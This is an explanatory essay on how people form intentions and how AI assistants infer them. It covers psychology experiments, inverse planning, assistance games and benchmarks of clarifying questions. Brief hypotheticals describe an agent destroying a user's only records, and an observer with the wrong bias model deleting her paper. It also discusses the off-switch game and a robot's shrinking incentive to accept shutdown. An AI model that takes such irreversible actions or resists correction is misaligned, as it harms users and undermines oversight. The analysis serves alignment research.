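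The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, but the answers differed. Of those who read about harm, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 more people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When this put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not moved them out intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

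This is one of the sturdier results in the field. *Many labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 published findings with a total of 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. It found a somewhat larger effect than Knobe had, according to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (2026) reports that among 2,295 people in Germany, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 92.5% said the help was not. The size of the difference varied with gender, migration status and whether the person was a manager. But when researchers gave 416 Iranian university students a varied set of stories, none produced the effect.

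Psychologists and philosophers disagree about the explanation. Some think people say the chairman acted intentionally because saying he acted unintentionally would seem to excuse him. Others think that anger at the chairman distorts their judgement. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, found a weaker bias among people who reasoned more deliberately or took longer to answer, which gives some support to the idea that quick reactions play a part. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, note that Knobe's interpretation depends on an abstract summary of the story that differs significantly from the story itself. In the summary, the chairman merely foresees a side effect, but in the story he openly dismisses a colleague's warning, which could affect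 how people see him.

On another account, people call an effect intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the person wanted or didn't want it. This would explain the chairman's case without assuming that people are biased. If he had cared strongly about the environment, he would have stopped the harmful programme, so the harm depended on his attitude. He would have started the helpful programme for the profit, whatever his attitude.

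For intent alignment, the most useful result is that a small change of wording changes people's answers. *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* (Knobe and Burra, 2006) describes an experiment in which some participants answered whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" and others whether it was his "intention" to harm it. In the first group 87% said yes, compared with 29% in the second. For the helpful programme, the figures were 20% and 0%. The gap for the harm case grew when the philosopher Hugh McCann asked the same participants both questions, with 80% saying that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally and 12% that it had been his intention.

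So people can apparently separate a person's plan from the blame they assign to him, provided they are asked about the plan. If the engineer's agent destroys the only copy of her records while tidying up, her colleagues may well say that the agent did it intentionally. An investigator could conclude from their answer that the result was bad and that the agent could have foreseen it, but the answer would be weak evidence that the agent was trying to destroy the records.

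### The gap between intending and acting

A person can have a definite intention and not act on it. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined several earlier meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many others. He found that intentions predicted behaviour quite well by the standards of psychology but left most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The mismatch came mainly from people who intended to do something and didn't, and much less often from people who did something they had not intended to do.

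Correlations like these don't show that intentions *cause* behaviour. Someone who already exercises every day will probably intend to exercise tomorrow, and would probably do so anyway. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore analysed experiments in which researchers changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. A medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. The effect was weaker still in circumstances that encourage habits.

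One reason for the gap is that acting on an intention takes attention at the right moment. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) gives the example of a driver who misses her exit because she is changing the radio station, despite a clear sign and directions from her navigation system. A common remedy is what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention, a small plan that ties an action to a cue. Someone on a diet might decide to skip dessert when she orders dinner at a restaurant. Even if she forgets this during the day, opening the menu may remind her. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled experiments on such plans and found that they make people more likely to achieve their goals. This fits the idea that the original intentions were real but too vague to guide action at the right time.

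Some people who don't do what they told a researcher they intended to do have changed their minds since, and they may be acting perfectly well on their latest intention. In a 2016 review, Sheeran and Webb stress that intentions predict behaviour better when they stay stable over time. Much of the research also concerns health behaviour, such as exercise and diet, where people have to keep resisting temptation, unlike when they ask for a file to be sent this afternoon.

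The gap between what people intend and what they do creates two problems for an assistant. First, a person's past actions are an imperfect record of what she intended, and the engineer's habit of deleting old files may reveal very little about her intentions this week. Second, carrying out every intention a person announces would change her life more than she expects. Someone who says on Monday that she is going to resign may still be in the job in June, and may be glad that she had time to reconsider. An agent with access to her email could send the resignation letter within seconds, without giving her that time.

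### Why people choose what they choose

People seldom wonder why they did something they intended to do. Malle describes studies that coded college students' records of their daily thoughts and the text of three twentieth-century novels. When people wondered about their own behaviour, 73% of the cases concerned something unintentional, whereas 67% of the cases where they wondered about someone else's behaviour concerned something intentional. Malle's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own intentional actions, "or think they know" them, and so see nothing to explain.

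Others usually accept this authority, and they normally find out why someone did something by asking. But Malle notes that people can use this authority strategically. A schoolboy who has started a fight may give whichever reason is most likely to placate his teachers. Listeners therefore check whether a reason fits the facts. If Anne says that she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants, Ben may ask since when she has cared about his plants, or point out that it is four in the morning. Listeners can catch a lie or an implausible story this way, but they are much less likely to catch an honest mistake that sounds plausible.

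In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that such mistakes are common. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. Their explanations often draw on the same common-sense theories that an outsider would use, and are accurate when those theories happen to be correct.

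This conclusion is narrower than many people take it to be. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows things about herself that others don't, and they explicitly included her plans. On their view, the engineer can say reliably that she plans to have the folder tidy by Friday, but she may be much less reliable about why the mess bothers her or what made her delete files in the past. An assistant can therefore rely on her answer if it only needs the plan. Her stated reasons are a less reliable basis for extending the plan to new cases, because they may be no better than the assistant's own guess.

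Choice-blindness experiments seem to threaten even the narrower claim. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to substitute the other photograph. Participants failed to notice most of the switches and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some cited details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had.

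Hall and Johansson's group later found similar results with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, answers to a questionnaire on moral issues, and political opinions before a Swedish election. In a follow-up experiment with faces, participants who had received the wrong photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again, apparently because they had defended it as their choice.

The experiments show that a participant may not keep a good enough record of her choice to notice when she gets something else. They do not show that she had no intention when she chose. She did pick a face, and the researchers could not have tricked her otherwise. If an AI agent did something slightly different from what its user wanted, she could therefore sincerely approve of it, and might even explain why she wanted it that way. However, participants had no reason to suspect a trick, and in most versions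 they had little at stake. The engineer would be far more likely to notice that her only copy of the failed test was missing, at least if she needed it.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Which of two things a person seems to prefer can depend on how a researcher asks, though it should not if the person really prefers one of them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971. They gave people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other a small chance of a large one. When people had to choose between the two, they often took the safer bet. But when they had to say how much money they would want in exchange for each, many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier one.

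Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people handle the two questions differently. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and then adjusts it for the odds, usually by too little. Someone choosing pays more attention to the odds. The researchers found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino who were playing with their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor experimental methods were to blame, ran more careful experiments in 1979, and found the reversals again. Slovic later argued more generally that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whichever method the question suggests.

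This is a problem for any system that assumes a person's preferences already exist and only need to be looked up. If the engineer's agent asks which old files she wants to keep, she may look for reasons to keep each one, but if it asks which it can delete, she may look for reasons to delete them. She could give two different lists without changing her mind, and no preference she held beforehand would make one of them correct.

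But a constructed preference is compatible with a definite intention. Bratman says people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options, and the point of settling is that they no longer have to compare them. A gambler who has chosen the safer bet intends to play it, even if she would have put a higher price on the other. Once the engineer has told her agent to archive the records, the agent has a definite instruction, even if another question would have produced a different one. The research does, however, undermine the idea that the agent merely *discovered* her intention.

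### How definite different intentions are

There is a good case that these experiments make people look more confused than they are. Everyday life depends on people knowing what they intend. They arrange to meet at a particular time and place and usually turn up, and Bridewell notes that others plan around the assumption that people will mostly do what they have announced. Psychologists choose tasks in which something surprising might happen, and journals have tended to prefer results in which it did, so ordinary cases, such as someone saying she will buy bread and then buying it, go unpublished.

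*Many labs 2* shows one drawback of this preference. Only 15 of the 28 findings it tested (54%) produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Knobe's effect and preference reversals have held up much better than that, so defenders of the everyday view can't dismiss them as flukes, but they can say that the laboratory tasks are unusual. The stockings were identical, the bets were worth about the same, and a participant choosing between two strangers' faces had no use for either photograph. In each case people had little reason to care which option they got. These studies are good evidence about what people do when they are close to indifferent, but much weaker evidence about what they do when one option would mean losing a year's test records.

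If both sides are partly right, only some intentions are definite enough for an assistant to follow. To show which ones, the table sorts intentions into three kinds, using Bratman's theory and the experiments above.

| Kind of intention | What the person has probably settled | What she has probably left open |
|---|---|---|
| A concrete act in the near future: "Send this file to the reviewers now" | The action, the object and the time | Small details of how to do it |
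| A delegated task with several steps: "Tidy the project folder before Friday's review" | The result and the deadline | Most of the means, and what to do about surprises |
| An open-ended aim: "Keep the project in good order" | A general direction and perhaps some limits | What would count as success, and what to give up for it |

The order is an inference, because none of these experiments asked people to form all three kinds of intention and then measured how definite each one was. The top row has the most support, since people seem to know their current plans. But the evidence that they report those plans well is mostly everyday experience and the fact that even critics of introspection such as Nisbett and Wilson accept that they do. The middle row follows from Bratman's account of partial plans, which explains why a sensible planner would leave the means open but doesn't measure how much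 real users leave open when they instruct an AI system.

The bottom row applies the research on constructed preferences to cases that researchers have not tested. A person with an open-ended aim has to compare things she may never have compared before, such as a complete archive and a folder that newcomers can understand. She will probably work out the comparison when asked, and her answer will probably depend on the question, as it did with the bets. But choosing between two bets takes a minute, whereas she may have spent years thinking about how she wants her project to run, so her preferences might be more stable than a gambler's.

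The three kinds also overlap within a single request. The engineer may be unsure what "good order" means but certain that nobody should destroy the only copies of test records. A request that sounds definite can also leave something undecided. For example, an agent told to "Send this file to the reviewers now" may notice that the file contains a colleague's home address. She has decided that the reviewers should get the file today, but she probably hasn't decided whether they should get the address, because she doesn't know it is there.

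## How computational models infer intentions from actions and words

People rarely put everything they intend into an instruction, even when they know exactly what they intend, so an assistant has to infer the rest from what they say and do. Cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of how people infer each other's intentions, and alignment researchers have adapted some of them for machines. Most of these models use inverse planning, in which an observer works out which goal would make a person's actions sensible.

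### From actions to goals

Inverse planning starts from a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given goal would act. A common one is

$$P(a\mid g)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(a,g)\big)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $g$ is a goal, and $P(a\mid g)$ is the probability that someone with that goal takes that action. $U(a,g)$ is the utility of the action, or how well it serves the goal. The number $\beta$ represents how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. If $\beta$ is very high, she nearly always takes the best action; if it is zero, she chooses at random; and if it is negative, she tends to choose worse actions. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for each available action and scales the results to add up to 1.

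To get from an action back to a goal, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(g\mid a)\propto P(a\mid g)\,P(g)$$

$P(g)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and $P(g\mid a)$ is how likely it is now that the observer has seen the action.

Suppose a walker at a junction is going either to a café or to a library, and both seem equally likely. Turning left takes 2 units of effort if she wants the café and 4 if she wants the library. Turning right takes 4 for the café and 2 for the library. Utility is the negative of effort, so at $\beta=1$ a walker who wants the café turns left with probability $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+e^{-4})$, or about 0.88, and one who wants the library turns left with probability 0.12. If she turns left, the probability that she wants the café is $0.88/(0.88+0.12)$, or 0.88.

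The table shows the same calculation for other values of $\beta$. The last column covers the case where she passes ten junctions with the same costs and turns left at every one.

| Assumed $\beta$ | What the observer assumes | Probability of "café" after one left turn | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She usually takes the better route | 0.88 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.2 | She is only slightly more likely to take the better route | 0.60 | 0.98 |
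| −1 | She usually takes the worse route | 0.12 | Under 0.01 |

The walker does the same thing in every row, so the answer depends on the assumed human model. If she wants the café, more evidence helps an observer who merely thinks she is careless, but it makes an observer with a negative $\beta$ increasingly certain of the wrong goal.

A mistaken belief can make $\beta$ negative, even though few people try to defeat their own purposes. A walker who had confused the two buildings on her map would turn towards the library whenever she wanted the café. The engineer is also acting on a mistaken belief when she deletes records that she thinks are safe on the old server. An observer who assumes she knows the server is gone will conclude that she doesn't want the records.

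The answer also depends on which goals the observer considers and how likely each one seemed at the start. If the walker goes to the library nine days out of ten, a left turn at $\beta=1$ makes the café only 45% likely. Suppose instead that the observer also considers that she may be out for a stroll and equally likely to turn either way. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, the probability of the café falls from 0.88 to 0.59. An observer who leaves out the stroll will assign her a destination even though she may not have one. An assistant makes the same mistake if it considers only definite plans when the user hasn't made up her mind.

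### How closely inverse planning matches human observers

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people reason this way by showing participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze. Participants were told that the dot was an alien heading for one of three marked places, and were asked how likely each place was. In some mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to place B. When the dot went around the wall despite the gap, participants thought B less likely than when the wall was solid. Inverse planning predicts this, because going around the wall is a poor way to reach B only when the gap offers a better one.

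In three experiments, Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning with a rule of thumb based only on the dot's latest move. In the first experiment, participants judged the goal partway through the dot's journey. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they watched complete journeys and predicted which route the dot would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

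| Model of the dot | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal (16 people) | Future route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have a stop to make first | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb: its latest move reveals its goal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each column fits very well, but the third experiment has a different best model from the first two. People apparently adjust their ideas about goals to the task, and a designer who wants a machine to do the same has to decide which kinds of goal it should consider. The two successful versions resemble parts of Bratman's theory of planning, in which people mostly stick to their goals but sometimes reconsider, and adopt smaller goals on the way to larger ones. The rule of thumb did nearly as well as inverse planning in the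 first experiment because most of the dot's paths were simple. It failed in mazes where the latest move was ambiguous and only the earlier part of the path revealed the goal.

These experiments assumed that the dot could see the whole maze and so had no false beliefs. Researchers have since extended the method. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports that inverse planning models can closely match people's inferences about someone's beliefs, preferences, costs, habits and intelligence. It also notes that people revise their view of someone's state of mind after seeing a single action.

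Baker and colleagues tested their models against observers' judgments about the goals of moving dots. The dots had no actual goals, so the judgments could not be right or wrong. The results are good evidence that people interpret simple movements by something like inverse planning, but they don't show how often people who do this are right about one another's intentions.

### Instructions as evidence

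Speaking is also a kind of action, so a listener can ask why someone with a particular goal would choose particular words. Rational speech act theory, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman helped establish in 2012, models this reasoning mathematically. In this model, speakers choose words that will help a listener understand them, and listeners interpret the words on that assumption.

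Suppose the engineer tells her agent to archive "some of the old records". The literal meaning of "some" doesn't rule out all of them, so a literal listener would think she is equally likely to want all the records archived or only part of them. But if she had wanted all of them archived, she could have said "all", which nobody would misunderstand. If speakers choose among true descriptions in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would understand what they want, someone who wants all the records archived says "some" a third of the time and "all" the other two-thirds, while someone who wants only part of them archived always says "some". When the agent hears "some", the probability that she wants only part of them archived therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

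*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that combines this kind of reasoning with inverse planning. In one test setting, a person wants one of four gems in a maze of locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors for her. In one problem, she asks for a red key when there are three. An assistant that took her request literally might bring any of them. This one considers both her words and the direction she has been walking, works out which gem she is probably after, and brings the key that opens the way to it.

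One model treats the human as a cooperative planner. She makes a plan for both herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions a few important steps aloud. For each possible goal, the assistant calculates how likely someone with that goal would be to walk as she did. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express the steps of her plan in the words she used. The assistant multiplies these probabilities to measure how strongly the evidence supports each goal.

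Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the assistant leave its own actions out of this calculation, treating them as its own choices and not as evidence of what the person wants. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far could reason that a sensible joint plan would have given it something to do, conclude that the person must want a gem she can reach without help, and go on standing still.

In the maze problems, the method gave the person's true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both her words and her actions, 0.55 when it used only her words, and 0.31 when it used only her actions. One hundred people who judged the same kind of problem averaged 0.67. In a simulated household, where the goals were tasks such as laying a table, the method scored 0.63 with both, 0.37 with words alone, and 0.25 with actions alone. A perfect score was impossible because in some problems the evidence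 fitted several goals equally well. The method also completed partial instructions, so when the person asked for one red key but needed two, the assistant brought both.

This is good evidence that words and actions together reveal more than either does alone. It is weaker evidence about real users, because the researchers wrote the problems and used a simulated principal who planned sensibly to measure how much the assistant helped. The assistant also checked every possible goal in turn, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge won't work when there are very many goals. An office request like "tidy the folder" could mean a great many things.

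Zhi-Xuan was also the first author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which criticises the assumption that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences. The two papers can be reconciled, because it is reasonable to treat someone as a nearly rational planner while she is collecting keys, even if that would poorly describe how she chooses a career.

### Assistance games and when to ask

An assistant often has to act before it is sure of the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, models this situation as a two-player game, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot both score according to what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. So the robot has a reason to learn by watching her, and she has a reason to teach it. The paper shows that doing a task as well as possible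 may not be the best way to teach, because a different demonstration can reveal more about what she wants.

The scoring rule is a mathematical version of Christiano's *de dicto* reading, since the robot aims at whatever the human wants. It also gives the robot a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot that can either act or let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is uncertain about what she wants and expects her to decide sensibly, it does better by leaving the decision to her. This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain about what she wants, or if its model of her predicts frequent mistakes.

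The same reasoning applies to asking questions. Suppose the engineer's agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it has misunderstood "tidy". A misunderstanding would mean a loss of 10 units for her, and answering a question would mean a loss of 1. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is $0.2\times 10=2$, which is more than the loss from answering a question, so it should ask. If the chance of error is only 5%, the expected loss is 0.5 and it should not. With these losses, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 10%. If the mistake would destroy the only copy of her records, a loss of 1,000 units, it should ask whenever the chance is above 0.1%.

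These figures hold only if the answer removes all doubt. If there were still a 12% chance of error after the engineer replied, the question would have reduced the expected loss by only 0.8, which is less than the loss from asking it. Such an error could occur if she misunderstood the question, or if she made up a preference to answer it and later regretted her answer.

The agent estimates its chance of error using its model of the human. An agent that saw the walker turn left and assumed a $\beta$ of 1 would estimate a 12% chance that she was not going to the café. If a wrong guess carried a loss of 10 and asking a question a loss of 1, it would ask her. An agent that assumed a $\beta$ of 2 would estimate the chance at about 2% and not ask. If the correct value were 0.2, the real chance would be 40%. An assistant with an overconfident human model therefore asks too little, and it cannot detect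 this from its own calculations.

Exact solutions to assistance games are usually too hard to compute, and they may assume that people reason more strategically than they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues simplify the problem by choosing a model of the person in advance. Their assistant then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals it still considers possible. When the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that gives access to both of the gems she might want. The method can find safe actions like this one, but it does not plan ahead to gather information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarifying questions to future work.

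### Why behaviour does not settle a person's goals

So far the observer has had to assume a human model, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation would make this assumption unnecessary. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour. Even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function is consistent with her behaviour, because some planner would always turn it into exactly those actions.

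The engineer's habit of deleting files before reviews, for example, fits all of these explanations:

- She wants a tidy folder and goes about it sensibly.
- She wants an untidy folder and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- She wants nothing, and deleting files is just what she does.
- At each moment, she wants only to perform the action that she is performing.

Each explanation can predict everything she will ever do, so watching her for longer won't rule any of them out. The proof also applies to what she says when asked, because her answers are part of her behaviour. The planner that makes her act against her wishes could also make her misreport them.

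Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. Reversing both her wants and the way she pursues them turns a program for the sensible explanation into one for the opposite explanation, with very little extra code. The explanations in which she wants nothing, or wants only what she is doing, are about as short as any explanation can be, because they need little more than a description of her behaviour, which every complete explanation must contain in some form.

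The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. They argue that any realistic account of human irrationality has to contain a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity still wouldn't distinguish the sensible explanation from its opposite.

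People still infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably, and that they did not get these from observation alone. A developer has to give an AI system similar assumptions, which may not be difficult for simple requests. Assuming that people mostly do things that bring them closer to what they want is enough to rule out that the engineer secretly wants an untidy folder. But that assumption doesn't determine whether she deletes old records because she doesn't want them or because she thinks there is a backup.

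In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano made the related argument that even with unlimited data on human behaviour, an observer would need a model of human error to work out what people want. Without such a model, a system that matched their behaviour perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

### Learning how people go wrong

A developer could have the system learn this model of error instead of writing it by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea and gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. People often underestimate how long a task will take, but an observer that treats all mistakes as random can't tell that she did. An observer with the wrong theory of her bias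 might do worse. If it thinks she cares too much about short-term pleasure, it might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues used simulated agents that moved around grids in search of rewards. Some agents were rational, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or either too confident or too cautious about risk. Each type also had a version that made random errors. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer which rewards the agents were pursuing. They scored each approach by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

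| Approach to the agents' biases | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that they have none | 67.0% |
| Assume that they make only random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases first from tasks where the goals are known | 89.5% |
| Start by assuming near-rationality, then learn biases and goals together | 86.4% |
| Learn biases and goals together with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

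The last row is unsurprising given Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Without a starting assumption, the network had no basis for selecting the agents' actual goals over any others that fitted their behaviour. Yet it was the best at predicting what agents would do. For the rational agent, it predicted 72% of actions correctly on new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started by assuming near-rationality. A system can therefore predict someone's behaviour better than other systems do and still infer almost nothing about their goals.

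Learning also introduced errors, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact model of rational planning, their score for the rational agent rose from about 87% to 98%. But the exact model did very badly with some of the agents that made random errors. Shah and colleagues recommend, as a compromise, that a system learn people's biases but start by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Their agents were all simulated, so the experiment can't establish how well such a system would learn the biases of real people.

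People's biases can even help an observer infer what they want, if the observer models those biases correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from her action which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about her overoptimism can tell which reward she prefers from the direction she takes.

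### How much a wrong human model matters

No model of human behavior is completely accurate, so it matters how much a model's errors affect the goals inferred with it. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a very small error in the human model can, in specially constructed cases, lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goal. They also found conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those conditions, improving the human model would reliably improve the inference, even if the model never became perfect.

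The walker example illustrates both possibilities. An observer who uses a $\beta$ of 0.2 when the correct value is 1 is less confident than it should be, but still thinks the café is more likely. An observer who doesn't realise that the walker has the map wrong reaches the opposite conclusion, and becomes more confident in it with every further turn she takes.

Many known biases are closer to the second case because they are systematic. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A model that assumes fixed preferences and random mistakes has to treat some of these answers as slips. Random slips should cancel out over many bets, but these keep going in the same direction. The model would infer a preference for the risky bet if most of its data were prices, and for the safe one if most were choices. Either inference would miss that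 the gamblers' answers depended on whether they were choosing or pricing.

### Language models as human models

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text by and about people, so they might pick up normative assumptions without anyone having to specify them. The text includes many sentences like "He meant to catch the early train but misread the timetable", which separate a goal from a mistake. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because writing is behaviour too. A developer who relies on this text assumes that people describe each other's aims and errors fairly accurately. That seems reasonable for ordinary requests, and the text gives the system far more information than a single value of $\beta$ does.

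Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a prominent attempt to build a general human model, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They took Meta's language model Llama and trained it further on written records of psychology experiments, covering more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices in some experiments with altered stories or structures.

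Critics doubt that Centaur works the way the human mind does. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall far longer strings of digits than people can. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes tests that replaced a task's instructions with an order to always give a particular response. Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may therefore rely heavily on patterns in earlier choices and too little on the instructions. This would be a serious fault in a model meant to help an assistant understand requests.

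Even if the critics are wrong, predicting choices is not the same as identifying goals, as Shah and colleagues' best predictor showed. Centaur could still be useful as part of inverse planning. A developer could describe a goal to it, ask what people with that goal would do, and use the answer as $P(a\mid g)$. In many psychology experiments, researchers tell participants what to aim for, such as earning as many points as possible, so the training data resemble the tasks with known goals that gave Shah and colleagues their best result. But an assistant's users have their own goals, and they may make different mistakes.

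Ordinary language models seem to overestimate how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4o, to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to always picking the gamble with the higher average payoff than to the choices people really made. The researchers also described someone's choices to models and asked what that person preferred. The models' answers agreed closely with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that other people act rationally. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

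Voudouris and colleagues scheduled a talk by Binz titled "Post-training makes language models less human-like" for their workshop on alignment. Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a text-predicting model to follow instructions and give helpful answers. If Binz is right, this training may also make the model worse at predicting what people will do.

An agent can benefit from sharing human observers' bias towards assuming that people are rational. When the engineer writes an instruction, she expects her reader to assume that she is being sensible, and she chooses her words accordingly. An agent that makes this assumption will usually understand her better than one that allows for every possible confusion. The assumption is less reliable for inferring her wishes from her deletion of old files, because she did not delete them to communicate anything.

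## Whether AI systems misread what users intend or disregard it

An AI assistant can misread what its user wants, or it can know what the user wants and do something else. A better account of human intentions would help directly with misreading, but much less with disregard.

Researchers have measured AI systems' misreading of users' intent in controlled studies, mostly with models from 2024 and early 2025. The evidence that systems disregard that intent comes mostly from developers' and evaluators' reports on particular incidents in 2026.

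### What models fill in when a request is incomplete

Misreading often starts with something the user never wrote down. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models guess these unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel assistant, for example, might need to warn people about the weather or remind them about visas. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. They compared how well three models met the same requirement when a prompt stated it and when it didn't.

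Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They were best at guessing requirements about format, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and much worse at those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as the weather warning (22.9%). The engineer's unstated wish is of this harder kind, because whether the agent archives or deletes her old records matters much only if they are the only copies.

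The guesses also changed between model versions. When OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another, the new version was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text unless the prompt asked for it. A user who relied on the old default could find that the same prompt no longer produced what she intended.

A language model proposed the requirements, partly by extracting them from real prompts, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three people considered important. The study therefore shows how well models match what a developer might plausibly want, not what a particular person intends. It also shows that accuracy could fall by 19% as prompts stated more requirements, so writing everything down is an imperfect remedy.

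### Why assistants seldom ask

A model that can't guess a requirement could ask about it. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for such questions in two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, and in a third set where a person played the assistant. They report that models are three times less likely than people to clarify something. The people in that comparison are the models' users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the models. People playing the assistant also clarified in 2% of their turns, so on this measure the models behaved much like human assistants.

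Users asked follow-up questions 15.6 times as often as the models did, but only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users had to correct or rephrase things in about 23% of their turns with models and 7% with people. The three sets of conversations involved somewhat different tasks, so exact comparisons are difficult, but the results suggest that models tend to guess what users want and then cover several possibilities at once.

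Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark from 1,740 real opening requests. Some call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up question and some for neither. Seven models chose correctly 23.23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right in 96.09% of the cases that needed no question and 2.22% of the cases that needed one, so they almost never asked anything.

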